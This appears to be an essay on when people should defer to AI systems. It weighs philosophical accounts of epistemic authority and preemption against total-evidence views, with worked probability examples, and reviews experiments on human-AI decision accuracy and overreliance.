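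Grundmann's version of preemption allows a person to use her own reasons if she has grounds for thinking that the authority missed them. He and Jäger disagree about what she should assume when she has no grounds for thinking either that the authority missed them or that it considered them. It is often easier to find out whether an AI system missed her reasons than whether a flight instructor did, because she may know what information the system received.

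Constantin and Grundmann also consider a layperson who can check a claim for herself. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but she looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet. They accept that she may use what she saw. They explain that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain of authority, because looking at the sky is at least as good a method as his. Jäger finds this explanation odd. If the layperson had seen the comet, she would have used the same method, so the astronomer would seem to lose his authority because he was right.

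The result is less strange on Grundmann's view that an expert's domain is defined by methods rather than objects. The astronomer remains better than the layperson at predicting the comet, but his expertise never gave him an advantage in seeing whether it was there.

### Outrageous verdicts

Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She says that such advice can defeat your belief that the doctor is an authority. Lackey questions how it could, since the advice is absurd only in light of other things you know about medicine, and preemption was supposed to stop you from using them. If you reject the doctor after comparing the advice with your other evidence, you seem to be weighing reasons after all.

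Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski can't answer in this way. A preempted reason can still make advice seem absurd, but it can't count against the advice, just as Fred can't refute the report about the red light by looking at the widgets again. Grundmann's own answer relies on reasons from outside the expert's field. If doctors prescribed thousands of pills an hour, you would have heard about it, so other doctors probably disagree with yours. Laypeople can also notice when an expert contradicts herself or another science.

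Grundmann thinks reasons like these are enough to reject six of the eight outrageous judgments he considers. He accepts that such reasons are sometimes unavailable. For example, a patient in an isolated community who could learn nothing about other doctors might have to believe the advice about the pills.

To make this less shocking, he points out that many true claims seem obviously false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door that doesn't hide the car, then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, but studies have found that about 85% of people keep their original choice. Someone who rejected every expert judgment that seemed absurd would reject the correct advice to switch.

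Even so, if the doctor tells the isolated patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, it seems far more likely that he is joking or has lost his mind than that the pills would be good for her. Grundmann replies to a similar worry by arguing that the patient needs independent evidence of such an error, and that the absurdity of the advice doesn't provide it. But this reply assumes that she already had very strong evidence of the doctor's competence. Grundmann concedes that when the evidence of expertise is weak, the expert's judgment only partly undercuts the layperson's reasons, and she may be able to reject that judgment simply because it is outrageous.

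That concession applies to a lot of chatbot use. Someone who asks an untested chatbot about a drug interaction has little evidence that it is an authority. If it recommends an absurd dose, she can take that as a sign that it isn't one.

### Corrupt communities and predatory experts

Lackey's next objection concerns people who trust the wrong authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists might judge, as conscientiously as she can, that the group's leaders are her best guide to the truth, because the beliefs she uses to make that judgment came from the group. She would then meet Zagzebski's conditions, and under preemption she should set aside her own evidence against what the leaders say. If she later loses faith in them, she may have little evidence of her own to rely on, because she never saw any need to gather it.

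Jäger replies that this is a problem only if a person's opinion of a source is enough to make it an authority. If an authority must actually be better placed than its followers, the group's leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people choose better authorities. That matters because, as far as either can tell, a follower of the leaders and a patient with a good doctor may be applying the preemption principle in exactly the same way.

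Grundmann discusses a similar case from Lackey, in which a trusted pastor tells a woman that women are morally inferior to men. If she has access to other moral experts who disagree, she can reject the claim. If she lives in an isolated community without such access, he accepts that she should believe the pastor, since rational beliefs can be false. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because she may have seen a great deal of evidence that the women around her are no worse than the men, and under preemption she may not use it.

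In a later paper, Lackey considers experts who abuse their position. Hexsel discusses her example of a gynaecologist who assaulted patients over 30 years while pretending to treat them. If he tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, preemption seems to require her to believe him.

Hexsel replies that the patient can recognise her doctor's assurance as no evidence either way, because he would say the procedure was standard whether it was legitimate or an assault. She needs no knowledge of gynaecology to see this, only a general knowledge of how abusers behave. The tenant could reason the same way about his assistant if he knew it would tell him the deposit was his whatever the law said.

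This works once the patient suspects the doctor, but she also needs a reason to suspect him. Hexsel thinks the doctor's conduct can provide one by showing that he may be insincere, which seems right. But the patient may have to rely on her own idea of what a proper examination involves to recognise the conduct as suspicious, and that idea is close to the kind of reason preemption was meant to exclude.

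### Understanding and the basis of a belief

Preemption might help people reach true beliefs without helping them understand anything. Jäger argues that some authorities, whom he calls Socratic, mainly help others see how the reasons on a question fit together. A good teacher wants a pupil to see which parts of her reasoning were sound and where it went wrong, rather than discard it and copy down the answer.

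Grundmann replies that understanding can come later. The pupil first believes the expert, and then practises reasoning about the subject without relying on the results. Once she can reliably reach the expert's answers by her own reasoning, she counts as an expert too, and her beliefs can rest on that reasoning. A medical student could do this with a good classifier by believing its verdict and then trying to work out how she could have reached it herself. This seems to answer the worry about what she should believe in the meantime. It does less to defend Zagzebski's further claim that preemption is part of what it means to take someone as an authority, since a pupil can treat a Socratic teacher as an authority without adopting any verdict from him.

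Katherine Dormandy's objection, as Jäger reports it, is that preemption can make a person give up a good basis for her belief. Suppose a radiologist sees signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, and then an AI system also reports pneumonia. If its verdict preempts her reasons, she should still believe that the patient has pneumonia, but only because the AI system reported it. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger likewise argued that preemption causes particular trouble when a person and an authority already agree.

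Dormandy also argues from probability that if an authority's belief and a person's own reason are independent and both support a claim, together they support it better than the authority's belief does alone. Grundmann replies that it is still safer to rely on the expert, because a layperson who agrees with an expert may have reached the right answer by luck. But this shows only that the expert's judgment is the better of the two reasons. In the example with independent errors, agreement raised the chance that the AI was right from 90% to about 95%, even though the user was much less reliable. Grundmann's reply succeeds if and only if the radiologist's reading adds nothing to what the AI has already used.

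Preemption may do less lasting damage to the basis of the radiologist's belief than Dormandy fears. Suppose she later learns that the AI was faulty. If its verdict had only undercut her own reading, she should be able to use that reading again, just as Fred could trust his eyes again if he learned that his colleague had lied about the red light. But if she had stopped examining X-rays because the AI was so good, she would have no reading to return to.

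### Whether AI makes the objections worse

Lange argues that AI systems strengthen three of these objections. The first is that authorities can miss a layperson's reasons. He expects people to assume that an AI system has already considered whatever they know, because these systems are opaque and often have impressive records. Second, he thinks people will find it harder to escape a corrupt source, because AI systems don't show hesitation, self-doubt or the other signs by which we recognise a failing expert. The third objection concerns the basis of belief. Lange points out that many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who defers gives up her own grounds and gets no others in return.

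A classifier that outputs a single word provides no reasons, but a chatbot will generate reasons for almost any answer. If the user can check them, she gains her own grounds for the answer and is better off than Bocheński was with his instructor. Reasons she can't check help her much less. As Lack and colleagues warned, the reasoning a model displays doesn't always reflect the process that produced its answer. A novice might even become more confident in an answer because it comes with reasons, although she can't tell whether they are good.

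AI systems now sometimes express doubt, but the models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged in only about a quarter of their wrong answers. A user who relied on hedging to spot mistakes would have missed most of them. Better systems may give clearer warnings, but occasional hedging alone doesn't remove Lange's worry about undetected failure.

Chatbots do have other signs of failure that are easier to check than a human expert's, such as giving contradictory answers to the same question. However, a consistent mistake would pass this test, and a rival model might well repeat it. This gives Lange's worry about entrenchment some support, whether or not the systems express doubt.

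He predicts that people will think AI systems have considered everything, but he offers no data on how often this happens. If he is right, people will misapply Grundmann's version of preemption, which requires them to keep using any reason they have grounds to think the authority missed. The patient with the mole is well placed to do this, provided she remembers that the classifier's only input was one photograph.

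## Weighing an AI's verdict with one's own evidence

On the total evidence view, the patient whose mole changed shape should weigh the classifier's verdict together with her own memory. Her other reasons still count, even though the verdict may outweigh all of them.

Lange adapts the view to AI. His general principle is that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority as a "contributory" reason, which she adds to her own reasons for or against a claim. He also gives a more definite rule. She should withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of the following holds:

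- The claim lies outside the domain for which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she should defer.

Earlier cases illustrate all four conditions. The man whose skin type was missing from the classifier's test faces a domain mismatch, and the tenant who learns how developers trained his assistant has evidence of bias. The woman whose two chatbots disagree has conflicting authorities, if they are authorities at all. The patient with the mole has a reason that a single photograph couldn't show. Lange suggests that someone in her position either tell the system the reason and ask again, or weigh it against the verdict herself.

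Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify for this kind of deference. A system needs sustained accuracy in its domain and continuing checks on its reliability, and its users need some way to find out when one of the four conditions holds. Some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. He says an advantage of his account is that it explains why distrust of a system with a poor record can be reasonable, rather than mere dislike of new technology. That seems right, but it doesn't favour his view over preemption, since preemptionists also tell people to defer only to sources they have good reason to regard as authorities.

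### How much separates the rule from preemption

When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's default is that the user believes the system's output, and her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. This is surprising for a total evidence view, because a preemptionist would give her the same advice.

Preemptionists allow exceptions. The version Hexsel defends, like Grundmann's, lets a layperson use evidence from outside the authority's domain and evidence she has reason to believe the authority ignored. Signs of bias undermine the assumption that the source is an authority, so preemption no longer applies. Grundmann also lets laypeople take disagreement among experts into account. So someone who switched from Hexsel's version to Lange's rule would rarely have to change a belief.

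Where the two differ, Hexsel's version sometimes gives more exact guidance. If the classifier missed the change in the mole's shape, the patient may use that fact, but her impression that the mole looks harmless stays preempted because the classifier also assessed its appearance. Lange's rule only requires her to withhold or reconsider her deference.

His rule is also all-or-nothing, although the strength of evidence varies by degree. Suppose an AI system that is right 90% of the time answers yes to a yes/no question, and an independent specialist who is right 80% of the time answers no. The odds on yes are then 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the specialist were right only 60% of the time, the odds would be 6 to 1, or about 86%. Her disagreement matters less as she becomes less reliable, but there is no cutoff below which she is no longer "comparably reliable" and her opinion stops counting.

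A larger difference appears when a person and a system judge the same evidence separately. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system examine the same X-ray and disagree. She can't point to anything the system missed, so neither Hexsel's exception for ignored evidence nor Lange's condition about unconsidered reasons applies. Unless she is a comparable authority herself, both Hexsel and Lange would have her adopt the system's verdict and give her own no weight. But if her errors are independent of the system's, her disagreement is evidence that the system is wrong. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 70% of the time, the chance that the AI was right fell to 79% when they disagreed. Lange's general principle would let the radiologist use this evidence, but his rule excludes it.

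### The expert principle

Formal epistemologists often express deference as a condition on probabilities. In its simplest form, which can be called the expert principle, it is:

P(p, given that the adviser's probability for p is x) = x

Someone who defers to a weather forecaster in this way becomes 30% confident of rain after hearing a 30% forecast. It doesn't matter whether she was 10% or 80% confident before, because her earlier opinion doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

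For a user who knows nothing else relevant, the principle holds if the adviser is calibrated and fails if the adviser is overconfident.

The principle looks like preemption in mathematical form, but it covers only what to believe given the adviser's figure and nothing else. Preemption needs a stronger claim, in which E is the user's own evidence:

P(p, given that the adviser's probability for p is x, and given E) = x

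A defender of the total evidence view can accept the expert principle but reject the stronger claim. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on how E relates to the evidence the adviser's figure is based on.

### What the system has already counted

Suppose half the lesions that a clinic examines are malignant. A patient's mole has looked the same for years, and on that evidence alone the chance that it is malignant would be 30%. A calibrated program that has received only a photograph puts the chance at 90%. The odds start at 1 to 1. The photograph multiplies them by 9 (90 to 10), and the mole's history multiplies them by 3/7 (30 to 70):

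1 × 9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9, which is a probability of about 79%

This assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent in the sense that, among malignant lesions and also among harmless ones, the photograph carries no information about whether the mole has changed. If the program had instead received the mole's history and allowed for it properly, the answer would stay at 90%, because adjusting the figure again would count the history twice. If the photograph already reflected half the weight of the patient's evidence, so that only a factor of √(3/7) was left to apply, the answer would be about 85%. Averaging 30% and 90% gives 60%, which is wrong in all three cases.

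The right answer also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 10% of the lesions the clinic sees are malignant, and the patient's estimate of 30% and the program's estimate of 90% both take this into account. The patient's own evidence, perhaps a recent change in her mole, now raises the chance of malignancy. It multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and the photograph multiplies them by 81. If the two are independent, the combined probability is about 97%. A patient who treated her 30% as evidence against the program's 90% would lower her confidence when she should raise it.

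So 30% and 90% can combine to give 79%, 90% or 97%, depending on facts that a patient may not know. This makes Lange's suggestion of giving the system the missing fact and asking again more attractive, because the user no longer has to combine the figures herself. The philosopher Adam Elga describes treating an adviser as a "guru", which means believing what the adviser would believe if it had your extra evidence. A user can often find out what a chatbot would conclude by typing in the evidence. The new answer is useful only if the chatbot responds to the fact rather than to the user's wishes, so it helps to start a new conversation and leave out her own conclusion. A classifier that accepts only photographs can't use the fact, so the patient will need to tell a dermatologist.

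Her own evidence can also matter because she may doubt the program's reliability. Suppose the program did take the mole's history into account, but she is only 80% sure that it is reliable. She should be 90% confident that the lesion is malignant if the program is reliable, and go back to 30% if it isn't. Her overall confidence should therefore be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. Lange cites a formal defence of total evidence views that, like this calculation, starts from the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. On this approach, full preemption is the special case in which a person is certain that the source is better placed than she is. She should rarely be certain of that about a chatbot, though her own opinion might make very little difference with a well-tested classifier.

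### Advisers unsure of their own reliability

The expert principle can't be followed consistently when an adviser's probabilities include doubt about the adviser itself. Suppose the woman with two prescriptions knows that one of two models is the better judge of drug interactions, but not which. She decides to adopt all the probabilities of whichever model is better. Model A gives a 70% probability that A is the better judge. On the supposition that A is the better judge, she must be certain that it is, so she can't also adopt A's 70% probability, as her plan requires.

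Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such advisers modest in *Deference Done Better*. If the expert principle applies to every question, nobody can consistently defer to an adviser who might be modest. This result is unwelcome because a good adviser should sometimes doubt its own judgment.

Dorst and colleagues show that a popular repair to the principle is too weak. Under the repair, the user adopts the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This removes the contradiction, because Model A would then be certain that it was the better judge. Suppose, however, that there are two possibilities, the user thinks them equally likely, and the expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. If the expert learned that its probabilities were the expert's, it could work out which possibility was true. Its corrected probabilities would therefore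 always be right, and the repaired principle would be satisfied. But the uncorrected expert would always bet on the wrong side, so nobody should let it place a bet for them.

They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to give them "power of attorney". The user would rather have any decision she might face made with the adviser's probabilities than with her own, though still according to her own goals. Suppose the adviser gives the first possibility 90% whenever it is true, and gives the second 80% whenever that one is true. She should gladly let this adviser decide, but she shouldn't copy its figures, because when it gives the first possibility 90%, she can be certain that possibility is true.

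Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that if the user learns that the adviser's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, her own estimate should also be at least *t*. Both are equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than her own on every reasonable measure.

It matters that this covers every reasonable measure, because a better Brier score isn't enough. In an example adapted from theirs, an adviser gives a claim a 90% probability half the time, and in those cases the claim is true 80% of the time. The rest of the time it gives the claim 40%, and the claim is always false. Lower Brier scores are better, and a user who stays at 40% has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.165 for the adviser. But suppose the claim is that two drugs are safe together, and the woman wants to be at least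 90% sure before she skips a call to the pharmacist. If she lets the adviser decide, she will skip the call when the drugs have only an 80% chance of being safe. So an AI system can be more accurate than its user on average and still be the wrong one to make a particular decision.

People rarely want to hand over every decision. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. When deference covers only one question, an adviser with no self-doubt can merit power of attorney over that question and still fail the expert principle. Suppose an adviser gives a claim 100% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, and is right in both cases. The rest of the time, it gives the claim 60% when the chance is really 50%. A person shouldn't copy the 60%. But if her own confidence would otherwise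 always be 50%, she can expect to do at least as well by letting the adviser make any decision that depends only on whether the claim is true.

A user who correctly combines the AI's estimate with her own evidence can expect to be at least as accurate as if she had deferred to the AI or decided unaided. But people may not combine the two correctly.

### What happens when people combine their judgment with an AI's

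Many experiments have compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. Researchers often express the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people using AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Combining the two led to losses on decision tasks and significantly larger gains on content-creation tasks. It led to gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone outperformed people.

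*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, shows the same overall pattern across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so the larger loss in the newer one doesn't show that the problem has grown. Luck may account for a little of the loss, because when people and AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably been slightly lucky.

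Studies of medical diagnosis show how widely the benefit varies:

| Participants | Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, general cases | Two randomly assigned groups | 74% | 76% |
| 68 medical students, rheumatology | Two randomly assigned groups | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 27 mid-level orthopaedic physicians, rare diseases | Same physicians before and after advice | 42.2% | 68.8% |
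| 15 senior orthopaedic physicians, rare diseases | Same physicians before and after advice | 58.7% | 83.3% |

The figures for the 50 physicians come from a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, and graders scored their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The two-point difference between physicians with and without the language model was not statistically significant. The model alone scored about 90%, 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model would therefore have scored about 14 points higher by submitting its answers unchanged. They didn't necessarily reject good advice in all those cases, because a physician who asks the model one narrow question may never see the diagnosis it would have given for the whole case.

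The students gained far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 85.3% of students with a model correctly diagnosed a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, while none of those without one did. People who know little about a question have few good reasons to override a model's answer, so they probably lose little by accepting it.

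The orthopaedic results come from *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same cases twice. The senior physicians' lead hardly narrowed, from about 16 points to about 15, although both groups had the same model's suggestions. This suggests that knowing the subject still helped, perhaps because the senior physicians were better at judging which suggestions to accept.

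A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. The more experienced physicians did better at first, but the differences between levels were no longer significant after the physicians saw a model's suggestions. If the more experienced physicians had been good at catching the model's mistakes, they should have kept some of their lead. But with only five cases and seven physicians at each level, the study could easily have missed a modest lead.

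The way a system presents its advice can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians who received a model's advice on radiology cases did better overall than those who received none. But the gain was only 5 percentage points with the model's standard output and 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses, and neither gain was statistically significant. So a disappointing result for one form of advice doesn't show that people can't use advice well. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from realistic settings as limited and mixed, which still seems fair.

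These scores show the effect of overriding an AI only indirectly. The best evidence on when overriding helps comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that human-AI combinations brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where they were worse. A natural explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. If so, overrides help most in areas where people already had less reason to defer.

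### Whether this supports human oversight

Lange claims that his view explains reasonable distrust, keeps experts active enough to preserve their skills, and provides an *epistemic* case for human oversight, separate from moral concerns such as accountability. Because deference is only a default, someone has to notice when a system is operating outside its domain or when another authority disagrees with it, and then decide what to believe.

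The experimental losses don't refute this argument. Doctors who followed Lange's rule would have adopted the model's answer wherever none of his conditions held, and so matched its accuracy on those cases. The losses may only show that people don't follow such a rule. But the argument depends on overseers recognising the exceptions often enough to make up for the correct answers they overturn. Lange offers no evidence that they can, and the meta-analyses give some reason to doubt that they can when the AI is the better judge.

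Oversight could still improve accuracy if someone other than the overseer made the final decision. In the earlier example with independent errors, the user should never override the AI on her own opinion alone. But if she referred every disagreement to a specialist, the specialist would see 70% of the AI's errors while reviewing about a third of the cases. If the user's opinion were only a poorer reading of information the AI had already used, referring her disagreements would be no more useful than referring a random sample of cases. In the version of the example where she agrees with the AI 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the specialist would review 25% of the cases and see 25% of the errors.

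The four conditions also call for different overseers. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients a month is unlikely to detect a systematic bias, but testers who compile results from thousands can. A second program might detect that an uploaded photograph shows a coffee stain. Lange says that conflicts and domain errors require a human arbiter, but his epistemic argument supports a human only where a person has information or skill that the available systems lack. A patient who remembers that her mole changed has such information. A doctor who sees only the photograph the classifier received will add something only if she tends to make different mistakes.

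## How people defer to AI in practice

Under Lange's rule, a user defers unless she notices an exception, so the rule's value depends on what people notice. People might rely more on reliable systems than on unreliable ones, or they might rely on a single system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Doing one doesn't guarantee doing the other. For example, a driver may know from experience that her navigation app is usually right about traffic but not know which of today's directions is wrong.

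### Measuring reliance

In a standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's advice, and then answers again. The experimenter controls whether the advice is right, and can therefore calculate two separate rates:

- Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the participant accepts.
- Underreliance is the share of right advice that she rejects.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Three invented users see its answers and then give their own:

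| User | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 10% | 40% | 84% |
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Carla | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Ana and Ben both accept 80% of the advice, which is also the system's accuracy, but this match doesn't show that either of them trusts it as much as they should. Ben accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so his overrides are no better than random. Carla accepts all of the wrong advice, the worst possible overreliance, and is still 12 points more accurate than Ben.

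*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. By that standard, only Ana does well, and real participants often resemble Ben. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode about 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

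The participant's first answer matters because people can agree with an AI without deferring to it. If Ben would have given ten of his sixteen wrong answers anyway, the AI misled him only six times. Some important experiments don't ask for a first answer, which makes their results harder to interpret. Asking for one also has drawbacks, since people may cling to an answer they have already written down, and few chatbot users write one down before asking.

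Open-ended work needs a different method. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) tracked how much of the plausible misinformation planted in a chatbot's replies reached participants' finished work. This method is closer to how people use chatbots, but it measures only overreliance, so a participant who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would get a perfect score.

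Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that task features can change how much people rely on an AI without changing how much they say they trust it.

### Older findings

Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews some of this work. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. A 2012 review of systems that advise doctors found that relying on them too much could lead users to adopt wrong judgments.

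In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which the researchers called "algorithm aversion". In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgment in structured tasks. These findings are compatible because someone can prefer an algorithm at first and then give up on it too quickly.

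Newer work doesn't show a single tendency either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions a study in which people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, even against their own interests and those of others. In another, people who researched products with a chatbot-style search tool tended to accept the first answer they got, including on hard tasks where the tool did badly. But in a third, some users hesitated to accept predictions from models far more accurate than people, even when given explanations. It therefore seems more useful to ask whether people can tell when to trust AI than whether they trust it too much in general.

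### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 American participants, recruited online, 40 questions each with a language model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

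The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates favored the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So these probabilities carried information about the models' mistakes that their explanations mostly failed to convey.

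Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This finding is harder to generalise, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this set. But the selection doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

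In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their internal confidence. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step. They were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

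People respond to expressed doubt, so it should help if models express doubt when their internal confidence is low. To estimate the benefit, the researchers reanalyzed only the cases in which the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

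Even then, participants' own answers didn't become more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. They tended to disagree on questions where the model was less accurate than usual, but they got 33% of those questions right, while the model got 39% right.

This result suggests that a novice needs a better source to consult as well as the ability to tell when to doubt an answer. If the woman with two prescriptions correctly suspects that her chatbot is guessing, her own guess is no improvement. She does better to leave the question open and call a pharmacist, which the participants couldn't do.

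AI advice may make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, and they note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. In that case, answering more often could be an improvement. They also don't know what causes the effect. People might trust the AI, having an answer to hand might make it seem easier to commit to one, or fluent text might remove the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make them pause.

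### Explanations, sources and displays

The length effect fits a pattern in older research on explanations. *Is That Clear?* summarises studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong, without making the human–AI team more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that an "explanation" can increase trust even when its content is random. An explanation can therefore move someone from Ben's position in the earlier table to Carla's without bringing them any closer to Ana's.

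*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found that, with a richer display of the AI's advice, participants accepted more of its correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) but caught fewer of its mistakes (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). They made better decisions overall because the AI was right three times out of four. Designers would therefore judge the display a success or a failure depending on whether they measured only overall accuracy or only overreliance.

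Some features seem to help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. The studies summarised in *Is That Clear?* found that showing sources could help users reject wrong answers, and that questions designed to prompt users' own reasoning could help them spot flawed claims. People also relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile. Measures that made users deliberate also reduced overreliance, but users liked them less, so a company that competes on user satisfaction has some reason to leave them out.

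*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to a source. The presence of a citation is therefore weak evidence that the reader has checked anything. People who didn't click weren't necessarily wrong to accept the summary, since many may have asked something trivial.

### Following an assistant that is often wrong

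Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments, most of the 1,372 participants could consult a GPT-4o assistant built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on roughly half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short justification.

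The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those with an assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, which suggests they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The label goes a little beyond the data. The researchers didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them the assistant's advice, and the assistant's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give on their own. Without an assistant, people got 45.8% of the puzzles right. A participant would therefore count as having surrendered even if they had thought the problem through and made the usual mistake before seeing that the assistant agreed.

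On puzzles where the assistant had a wrong answer, people consulted it and adopted that answer about 42% of the time. Their accuracy on these puzzles was 31.5%, 14.3 points lower than the 45.8% among people who had no assistant. As a rough estimate, if the assistant had no other effect, people would have answered correctly without it in only about a third of the cases where they adopted its wrong answer.

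More worryingly, people with the assistant were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Results for other traits were mixed. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice, but in the second, test scores didn't predict who followed advice. Limiting some people in the second experiment to 30 seconds per puzzle made them less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they told right advice from wrong.

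### Incentives, feedback and expertise

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of advice in general.

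The feedback couldn't have taught them which answers to doubt, because the assistant's errors were random. It could show them that the assistant was often wrong, and the money gave them a reason to work out the answer themselves. (The experiment always combined the two, so it can't separate their effects.) People in this group also did much better on the one puzzle that each participant had to solve without the assistant:

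| Group | Without assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Incentives and feedback raised accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was wrong and by about 22 points when there was no assistant. Compared with having no assistant, a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the control group. That difference may well be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle unaided. Even so, the improvement from incentives and feedback seems to have come largely from better reasoning in general.

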